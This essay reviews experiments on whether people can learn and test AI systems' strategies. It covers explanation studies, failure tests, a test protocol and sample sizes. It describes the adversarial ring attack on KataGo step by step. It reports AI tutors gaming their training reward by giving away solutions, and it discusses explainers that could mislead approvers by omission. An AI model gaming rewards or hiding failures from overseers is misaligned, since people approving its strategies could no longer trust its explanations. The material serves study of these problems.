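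It is less clear that people learned from the description of the signs. They also saw 50 correct answers, and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on building styles, correct answers alone taught people as much as answers with explanations.

The size of the signs gives a further reason for doubt. The largest verified difference was in the number of nodes, where the male and female averages were *d* = 0.30 standard deviations apart. Someone who always picked the eye with more nodes would be right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. This comes to 58%. If all five signs were independent and people could measure them perfectly, the combined distance would be

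√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.21² + 0.24² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

and the score would be 65%. The signs overlap, since a longer network of vessels tends to have more branches, and people were judging by eye. Yet they scored 66%. The effect sizes are uncertain, and the photographs in the test may have shown the signs more clearly than the 400 used to verify them. But participants may also have noticed something during practice that the presentation never mentioned. A group that practised with feedback but saw no presentation would help to settle this.

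Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of chick-sexing, philosophers' standard example of a skill that people can't put into words. Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who soon performed as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than teaching it, at least when people can see it in a single picture. A plan spanning several chess moves is probably harder to teach.

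Experiments that teach clinicians a sign discovered by a model appear to be rare, and Delavari and colleagues called theirs the first of its kind. Models may also find few new signs to teach. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, concludes that anomaly detection methods can identify established signs of retinal disease and treats the discovery of new ones as a future possibility.

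Participants learned what to look for, but the reported lesson gave no biological reason why male eyes should have more branching vessels. Without a reason, it is hard for them to judge where the signs apply. The researchers had excluded photographs that showed disease, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes may have additional differences between the sexes. An ophthalmologist who learned the five signs from healthy eyes therefore can't assume they work equally well in a diabetes clinic.

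## Can people tell when the strategy will fail?

People who learn a strategy from an AI system often can't tell when the strategy will mislead them, because explanations and demonstrations mostly cover cases where it works. The ophthalmologists who learned from healthy eyes had the same problem. In a *failure test*, people answer questions about cases where the strategy fails.

Imitation helps people less in this test than in the others, because the habitual answer to a failure question is wrong. In the other tests, people can predict much of what a system will do by assuming that it will do the usual thing, and in the game where early losses always led to better results, they could do well on new networks out of habit.

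People who know only a rule tend to apply it everywhere. *When rules stick too well* describes this in learners of Japanese who had picked up a grammatical rule for words that imitate sounds or feelings. Learners with low or intermediate proficiency extended the rule to classes of words where it doesn't hold, and only the most proficient didn't. An owner who keeps Rosa idle in August makes the same kind of mistake.

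In a failure test, someone who distrusts every schedule will catch every bad one without understanding the strategy. Researchers therefore have to include cases where the strategy works and score people on how well they tell the two apart, for instance with the sensitivity measure *d′*.

### What to ask

| Question | Example from the repair shop | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should you use the strategy here? | The delivery firm closes for two weeks. Should Rosa still wait? | No, because no vans will come. |
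| What if one condition no longer holds? | Mechanics can now break off a repair and finish it later. Does Rosa have to wait? | No, she can stop what she is doing when a van arrives. |
| What caused this failure? | Rosa was free on Tuesday morning, but one van went back late. Two had arrived at 9:05. | She can repair only one van at a time. |
| Can you tell? | The firm switches to electric vans. Will the schedule still work? | Not without finding out how long they take to repair. |

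When researchers remove conditions one at a time, they should also change a few things that don't matter, such as the colour of the vans. Otherwise people can assume that every change breaks the schedule.

If people can abstain, the scoring rule must penalize wrong answers, because people who lose nothing by guessing will always guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining scores 0. Someone who is right with probability *p* gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, people should answer only if they are more than 75% sure.

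A single item can also test whether people can apply what they learned from one failure to another case. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed a task, with an explanation of the conditions the team had not met. They then predicted what would happen on a second map. Participants did better when explanations listed both possible and certain conditions than when they listed only the certain ones.

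### Finding out why a robot failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had trouble making coffee. The researchers had trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, and it failed after they altered one thing. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so knowing about real coffee was little help.

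Singh and colleagues generated their explanations with a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will see after an action. An ordinary world model estimates Pr(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t* and *a*ₜ is the action. They trained a second model to estimate the reverse, Pr(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ). Given the action the robot should have taken and its result, this model generates an image of the kitchen in which the robot would have taken that action.

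The 33 people in the control group saw a video of the robot and four snapshots from it. The other 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Everyone named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

| What the researchers did | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
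|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 33% | 86% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 42% | 84% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 3% | 27% |
| All four scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The improvement is large and statistically significant in every row. But the pictures showed roughly the kitchen the robot had trained in next to the altered one, so people could name the change by comparing the two, without knowing how the robot chose its actions. They also diagnosed failures they had already watched, which is easier than predicting them.

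The last scenario was the hardest, probably because the recipe gives no reason to suspect an object it doesn't use. The robot depended on that object only because of how it had learned. Even with the pictures, nearly three-quarters of people missed it.

People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied with the error reports and reported more trust, although the robot had failed in all four scenarios. Their greater trust is reasonable if they meant trust in the reports. Singh and colleagues interpret it as trust in the robot, which is harder to justify because participants had watched someone make it fail by moving an object.

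### A flaw that eight people noticed

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied a flawed agent without telling participants about the flaw, whereas Singh and colleagues told theirs that something had gone wrong. The agent controlled a tank in a simple war game and chose which of four objects to attack, gaining points for hitting enemies and losing them for hitting friends. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, predicted 14 of the agent's choices.

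After each prediction, some participants saw bars showing how many future points the agent expected from each of six sources, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Some saw maps showing which features of the game most affected its estimates. Others saw both or neither.

The flaw came from the agent's training. The agent sometimes attacked at random to explore the game, and even late in training about one attack in ten was random. Some of these attacks hit friends, so the agent's estimates came to include penalties for them. The random attacks stopped after training, but the penalties remained in the estimates. As a result, the bars often showed heavy losses from harming friends even when the agent was about to attack an enemy.

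When participants described how the agent worked, only 8 mentioned the flaw, and all 8 had seen the bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all 8 would come from that half is about (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The bars evidently helped, but most people who saw them did not mention the flaw.

More participants may have noticed the flaw, because Anderson and colleagues asked them to describe the agent's method, not its faults. But participants could notice the flaw without knowing its cause. One of the eight suggested that the agent feared being sent to a map with only friendly forts. That is a sensible guess from the bars, which contain no information about the random attacks in training.

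A prediction test would probably have missed this flaw, because the agent appeared to attack a friend only when it had no alternative. No group's predictions improved over the 14 choices, and none did better than guessing in the most counterintuitive situations.

People find some flaws much more easily than others. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders but couldn't see its own ship. Altered images of the game raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. Images can show directly what an agent fails to react to, whereas people looking at Anderson and colleagues' bars had to realise that a number was too large.

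### Explanations of bad forecasts

An explanation can also make a failure harder to catch. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a model that forecast a household's electricity consumption from the previous seven weeks' consumption, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Language models explained each forecast in short, well-written bullet points.

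To produce unreliable forecasts, the researchers made the figures for the previous weeks too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts when given no explanation and 15% when given one. The last two rows below show discrimination and acceptance bias, calculated from the published rates using the formulas for each.

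| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts accepted | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Unreliable forecasts accepted | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Acceptance bias | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced the judges' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. The table suggests instead that the judges became more willing to accept any forecast, while their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones (*d′*) stayed about the same. The standard error of the difference in *d′* is about 0.3, so that ability could have changed moderately in either direction. The practical harm to users is the same, because the judges would have flagged twice as many bad forecasts without the explanations.

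The explanations accurately described what had driven each forecast but didn't mention that the recent figures made no sense for the season. Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the inputs resemble the training data and showing any warning before the explanation. In the shop, the schedule could start with a warning that no van has come in for five days.

In another experiment, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Placebo explanations, which came from other weeks, raised confidence to 3.90, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. In the flagging test, confidence hardly changed. Both models are old, and nobody has shown that people would react to these explanations the same way.

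### Failures that the tester doesn't know about

A researcher normally has to know where a strategy fails before writing a question about that failure. Singh and colleagues knew what they had moved, and Lukassen and colleagues knew which figures they had changed. With a new strategy, perhaps nobody knows where it fails, and the failures nobody has thought of may be the most dangerous.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant mark, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A classifier counted as flawed if adding the mark to other pictures made it choose the class associated with it more than 85% of the time. 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed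 classifier.

The researchers warned one group about the possible marks but not the other. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the unwarned group detect that a classifier was flawed. Only one kind helped the warned group, and only when the marks were easy to see. That method measures how much a classifier relies on a concept the user has named, so people can use it to check for a mark such as stripes only if they already suspect it.

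This is partly because each explanation is about particular pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found that when a picture didn't contain the mark, the explanations for flawed and sound classifiers were too similar to reliably show which classifier was flawed. Likewise, an explanation of the repair shop's schedule for an ordinary Tuesday may be the same whether or not the scheduling system can handle August.

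*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws, but its proposed score measures the explanations themselves, not how well people use them.

Researchers can write some questions without knowing whether the strategy would work in the case they ask about. If the explanation of the schedule covers only petrol vans, an owner asked about electric ones should say that she can't tell, even if the schedule would work for them. This tests whether she knows the limits of her knowledge. But someone has to think to ask about electric vans, and an owner who is right to be unsure still doesn't know what to do.

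### Planted faults and solved games

Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the failures themselves. Rachum and colleagues plan to put known faults into agents and measure how well different explanations help a language model, rather than a person, repair them. In one example, an agent collects treasure on a small grid, but its *discount factor*, the amount by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay, is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 points that is two steps further away then counts as 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, so the agent prefers a nearby treasure worth 1 point. They published the plan in August 2026, without results. Planted faults make scoring easy, but they may not resemble the faults that strategies develop on their own.

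In some games, a computer solver can find the best move in every position, so researchers can look up natural failures too. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares agents trained by AlphaZero's method with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, the agents chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but all 60 games contained at least one mistake. They chose a best move in only 33 of 56 randomly generated positions. The solver's ranking also depends on how fast a move wins, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win. A tester should therefore pick positions where the agent's move turns a win into a draw or loss.

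Chomp gives a particularly clear failure condition. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with all the squares below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The solver gives each position *s* a number:

*g(s)* = the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that no position reachable in one move has

A player about to move from a position with *g* = 0 will lose against perfect play, so the best move is one that leaves the opponent in such a position. When only the top-left square remains, *g* is 0. When two squares in a row remain, the player can move to that position, so *g* is 1 and the player wins.

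In sample games on square boards, Kong and colleagues' agents found a perfect move every time one was available. They did so only 60.9% of the time on a 9 by 10 board and 47.4% of the time on a 10 by 11 board. Their opening move on these two boards was wrong in every game.

A researcher could build a test for people around this difference. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one. This leaves a row and a column of equal length, and the player then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. On a 9 by 10 board, the same opening leaves lines of unequal length, so the opponent can shorten the longer one to match and then copy the first player's moves. Someone who had only memorised the opening would play it on both boards and lose on the second.

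Solved games let a researcher sample failures at random, including ones that nobody suspected. But these games are small and have fixed rules, so they don't include failures caused by outside changes, as when the repair shop's schedule fails because the delivery firm goes on holiday.

### A weakness in Go programs

No computer can solve Go on a full board, but another AI system can search for positions in which a strong program makes mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker learned only from its own moves. It eventually won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs.

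The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the program then surrounds and captures. KataGo rates such rings as almost impossible to capture. For most of these games, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring. An explanation based on KataGo's evaluation would have been confident but wrong about who would win.

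Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur and one of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He set up a small group of stones, lured the program into surrounding it, surrounded the program's ring of stones, and held enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest available on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

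The 14 wins come from one player who knew the project well, but they are much better evidence of understanding than a written answer would be, because Pelrine had to bring about the failure condition himself against an opponent playing to win. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that many other players have since used the attack against strong programs. Like the chess grandmasters, they learned from examples, not from an AI system's written explanation.

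The attack can also fail against human opponents, because they can see the ring coming. A good question for someone who has just learned the attack is whether to try it against a person. Another question could use two positions that Wang and colleagues constructed to study KataGo's network. The positions differ by a single stone, and the ring is complete in only one of them. Someone who understands the weakness should distrust KataGo's judgment only in that position.

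Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. However, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that the weakness first came to light around 2020 or 2021 and that other programs shared it. The attacker's contribution was a reliable way to trigger it.

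Finding one failure doesn't show how many are left. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions with rings, nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Each helped against known attacks, but new attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games in some tests. Most of the new attackers used rings of a slightly different shape. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, so people seem to have a general idea of a ring that the programs lack.

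One new attacker, which didn't need a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where KataGo then couldn't legally take a stone back. A player who had studied every known ring could have passed any failure test written before this attack was discovered and still have trusted KataGo in that position.

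## How should a test be built if approval of a strategy depends on it?

Most experiments so far have tested whether an explanation helped people on average. Someone about to let an AI system run a repair shop also needs to know whether the people approving the strategy understand it well enough to reject it when they should. Even if an explanation raises scores by 20 percentage points, approvers may still miss half the failures.

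### A combined protocol

The protocol below combines parts of the experiments described earlier, none of which includes every part. Its central comparison goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a learning system *ultra-strong* if it could also teach people what it had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that this makes explanation an empirical matter of whether people can use what they were taught. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measure an explanation's effect as the score of people who study examples with the machine's explanation minus the score of people who study examples alone, so a negative result means the explanation did harm.

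1. The researchers write the questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark before they recruit anyone.
2. Everyone takes a pretest.
3. A computer randomly assigns people to four groups. Three groups study the same examples of the strategy, either with the real explanation, with a placebo explanation, or with no text. The fourth group gets nothing about the strategy.
4. All groups spend the same time studying. The fourth reads something unrelated.
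5. The researchers take away the AI, the explanation and any notes. Everyone then answers new questions on prediction, new cases and failure conditions, including cases where the strategy works.
6. Markers who don't know which group a person was in score the answers by their results.
7. Everyone takes a second test later, with different questions.

The examples-only group is important because people can learn as much from examples as from explanations, as they did in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. If the explanation takes twenty minutes to read, the examples-only group should get twenty more minutes with the examples.

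Scoring by results means that people don't lose points for disagreeing with the AI when their own choice is just as good. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, did this in an experiment on finding faults. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty part and chose where to test first. The best test divides the suspects in half, so that either outcome clears as many as possible. If a test separates a share *p* of the suspects from the rest, the expected information in bits is

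*H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A test that splits eight suspects four and four gives 1 bit of information, a two-six split gives 0.81, and a one-seven split gives 0.54. A participant who chose a slightly worse test than the best one therefore still got most of the credit, whereas a grandmaster who found a move nearly as good as AlphaZero's got none. For the repair shop, researchers could run each owner's schedule against last year's breakdowns and count the late vans and idle hours. Only prediction questions have to be scored against the system's behaviour.

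The delay before the second test should match the real gap between learning and deciding. If the owner reviews the schedule every three months, a retest after one day is too early.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose people solve 25% of the problems without the explanation and 46% with it, roughly what Schut and colleagues' grandmasters scored before and after their lesson. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting a real one. On a bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference must be at least their sum, 2.80 standard errors.

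An answer that is right with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much chance affects it. The number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = 2.80² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.54) / (0.46 − 0.25)² ≈ 78

This calculation treats the answers as independent, as they would be if 78 different people each answered one question. In practice, one person answers many questions, and someone who gets the first one right is more likely to get the next one right too. With 12 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the researchers have to multiply the number by

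1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

That makes about 164 answers, or 14 people, per group. Twelve answers from one person give about as much information as one answer from each of six people.

Fourteen is the optimistic figure. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 14 |
| A stricter threshold, to allow for comparing the explanation with three other groups | 19 |
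| A correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers | 28 |
| The placebo alone raises scores to 35%, so the comparison is 35% with 46% | 55 |

The last row is the most worrying, because researchers won't know how well a placebo works until they try it. These numbers also cover only one kind of question. Prediction, new cases and failure conditions each need their own twelve questions, because a total score can hide what people don't understand.

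When only a few experts exist, asking each of them more questions can't make up for the small number of people. At a correlation of 0.1, each group would need at least eight people even if everyone answered thousands of questions, but four experts split among four groups would put only one person in each.

The design suggested earlier for the grandmasters would work better for experts. It teaches each person only some of the strategies but tests them on every one. The test then compares each person's results on taught and untaught strategies, so differences in skill between people no longer matter. The number of answers needed falls to 78 × (1 − 0.1), or about 71, for taught strategies and the same number for untaught ones. Four experts could supply these if each answered 18 questions of each kind. At the grandmasters' seven to ten minutes per puzzle, this would take each expert four to six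 hours.

Questions about the same strategy tend to resemble each other, so the experts would need to study several strategies or answer more questions. The result would also hold only for those four experts, which is a serious limitation for a scientist but less so for an organisation where the same four will approve the strategy.

Comparing groups shows whether the explanation works, but not whether a particular owner should be approving schedules. An owner who misses 22% of failures would still answer 12 failure questions in a row correctly about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 12 questions rules out only miss rates of about 22% or higher, with roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% with the same confidence would take 59 correct answers in a row. Few people will answer that many questions, so a developer should use the available questions on the failures that would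 do the most damage.

### When developers train the explainer on the test

A developer with a good test may use it to train the explainer by rewarding explanations that raise people's scores. The explainer could then learn to teach people how to answer the test's questions instead of teaching them the strategy. If the test always includes the August closure, the easiest way to raise scores is to tell owners not to keep Rosa waiting in August. Those owners would pass the test but still leave her idle if the delivery firm went bankrupt in March.

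Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained AI tutors in mathematics by what a student could do afterwards. Their student was another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, because training takes many thousands of lessons and, as *StudentSim* (2026) points out, feedback from real students is slow and expensive. Each lesson went as follows:

1. The student tries a problem 16 times without help.
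2. The tutor discusses a different problem with it, one that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story.
3. The student tries the first problem 16 more times. It can see what it wrote during the lesson, but not what the tutor wrote.

The tutor's reward was the normalised gain between the two sets of attempts. A separate model also checked each lesson, and the tutor was penalised if the lesson contained a false statement or gave away the solution.

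Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem did not stop a tutor from just giving answers in a study by Macina and colleagues. When they removed the checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of lessons, up from 31% with the checks, but the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. According to Macina and colleagues, this student improved by about as much whether it worked out the solution or copied it. A copied solution also remains in the student's own notes. The comparison used only one training run of a small tutor for each version, but it shows that even a transfer test with unseen problems can fail to distinguish teaching from giving away answers.

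Training also removed teaching behavior that the test didn't reward. The largest tutor increased how often it asked the student to justify a step, from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves. But it stopped asking the student to work independently, because independent work pays off over several problems and each lesson covered only one. An explainer trained on an immediate test might likewise stop doing things that help people only a month later.

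No people took part, and a simulated student can be a poor substitute. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models instructed to act as students imitate real ones badly, and that models trained to do so are better but still limited. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained on one simulated student can learn shortcuts that work only on that student. Simulated students also take shortcuts themselves, such as answering from their own knowledge of the subject.

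Developers can make the test harder to exploit by asking independent people to write the questions. These writers gain nothing by making the explainer look good, but they may know little about an unfamiliar strategy and ask only about failures that everyone already expects.

Researchers can also write new questions for every round so that the explainer can't teach particular answers. But if the questions follow a fixed pattern, it can still teach the pattern. Macina and colleagues' new problems kept the structure of the old ones, so a recipe for each structure would be enough to solve them. New questions may also be easier or harder than the previous ones, so researchers should randomly divide one large set between the rounds.

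A third precaution is to keep some questions from the explainer and its developers. This protects the test only the first time the questions are used. Suppose developers write twenty equally good explanations and try each on a different group of 14 people, using the same hidden questions. The standard error of each group's score is about 5.6 percentage points. By chance, the highest of twenty such scores is typically 1.9 standard errors above the average, so the winning explanation would appear about 10 points better than it is, even though the developers learned nothing about the questions. To get an accurate score, they would have to test the winner again with new people and new questions.

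### Explanations that take the form of a conversation

Kim and colleagues, who imagined the conversational version of AlphaZero, call the general approach *agentic interpretability*. A model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it over several turns of conversation, and adapts to what it infers about that person's knowledge. If the shop owner's questions suggested that she thinks mechanics can interrupt a repair, the model would correct this before discussing the vans.

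Kim and colleagues describe the person as "entangled" in the method, because the person's replies become part of the explanation. Small differences in wording can also change the course of a conversation, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, but they still ultimately want to measure what people can do. Where researchers can't check a learner's answers against the system's, they can look at results, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

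The protocol can test interactive explanations if researchers assign people to an AI tutor instead of a text. A suitable placebo would be an equally long conversation with a model that has no information about the strategy. The result would apply only to the version of the tutor people used, and an update could invalidate it.

Deception is the harder problem, and Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour in a model that misleads people. They think it may be better to examine the model's internal workings directly for high-stakes uses, and approving a strategy that could do serious harm is one. They also argue that a deceptive model would struggle to avoid contradicting itself in a long conversation, especially if researchers were altering its internal workings during it.

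This argument is more convincing for lies than for omissions. A tutor that never mentions the August closure has no false story to keep consistent. It may also be able to predict what the owner won't think to ask, since it has been tracking what she knows. Someone other than the tutor therefore has to supply the failure questions.

### What a failed test means

When people do badly on the final test, the cause may be the explanation, the learners or the strategy. Researchers can check the strategy first by scoring the AI's own choices the same way they score people's. If the AI's schedules also produce late vans, the owners may have understood the strategy correctly.

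The pretest can reveal a problem with the learners. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried to use machine-learned rules to teach people noughts and crosses. They found no consistent effect among undergraduates, German school pupils or online workers. They suspect that the adults already knew the game and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised the game as one in which players captured territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. These wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice. Of 58 online workers with middling pretest scores, half saw only examples and correct answers, while the other half also read explanations of the machine's rules.

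The effect of the explanations depended on how far ahead people had to look. The explanations made no difference for wins in one move and helped for wins in two, where the short rule is to make a move that leaves you two ways to win and your opponent none. For wins in three moves, people did worse after reading the explanation.

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a *cognitive window*. An explanation does harm if the rule is too complex for people to take in whole, and doesn't help if applying the rule takes as much effort as solving the problem without it. The rule for three-move wins had seven parts, while people's written answers suggested that they could manage two to four. But the researchers estimated that limit from the same experiment whose results it was meant to explain. The benefit for two-move wins (*p* = 0.028) would also lose statistical significance under a stricter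 threshold for three comparisons, although the harm for three-move wins (*p* = 0.005) would not.

If an explanation lies outside the window, a better one may still work. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applies the same idea to the order of lessons, since people may understand a complex rule if they learn its parts first.

The circuit experiment compared two kinds of explanation of the same strategy. One group of participants saw only examples with feedback, a second also read explanations written by language models, and a third read short ones written by experts. All 144 participants then looked for faults in circuits, blockages in water pipes and a number in an ordered list. Halving the remaining possibilities applies to all three tasks. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved scores on any task, although AI judges had rated the language models'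 explanations above those written by experts for earlier experiments.

Ai and colleagues found that, among people who had started well, those who read the experts' text did better on circuits than either other group. This suggests that the strategy was learnable and that the AI's explanations were too long. But they found this pattern after the main analysis had failed, and they divided people by their performance on a single question. A proper pretest would have divided people much more reliably.

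Some strategies may be beyond human learning however well anyone explains them. In the 1980s, computers worked out perfect play for certain chess endgames with only five pieces. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of two bishops against a knight and achieved only partial mastery. They also sent thirteen grandmasters a perfect 71-move win with a queen against two bishops and asked them to describe its main phases. Three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private.

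Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters, though they may have ignored the letters because they were busy. No one gave them an explanation, so the episode shows only that experts couldn't readily find the ideas in the moves by themselves. A failed test can't prove that a strategy is unlearnable, because somebody may later find a better way to teach it. Roycroft's partial mastery took long study with the computer's database, far longer than the hour or two that most experiments allow.
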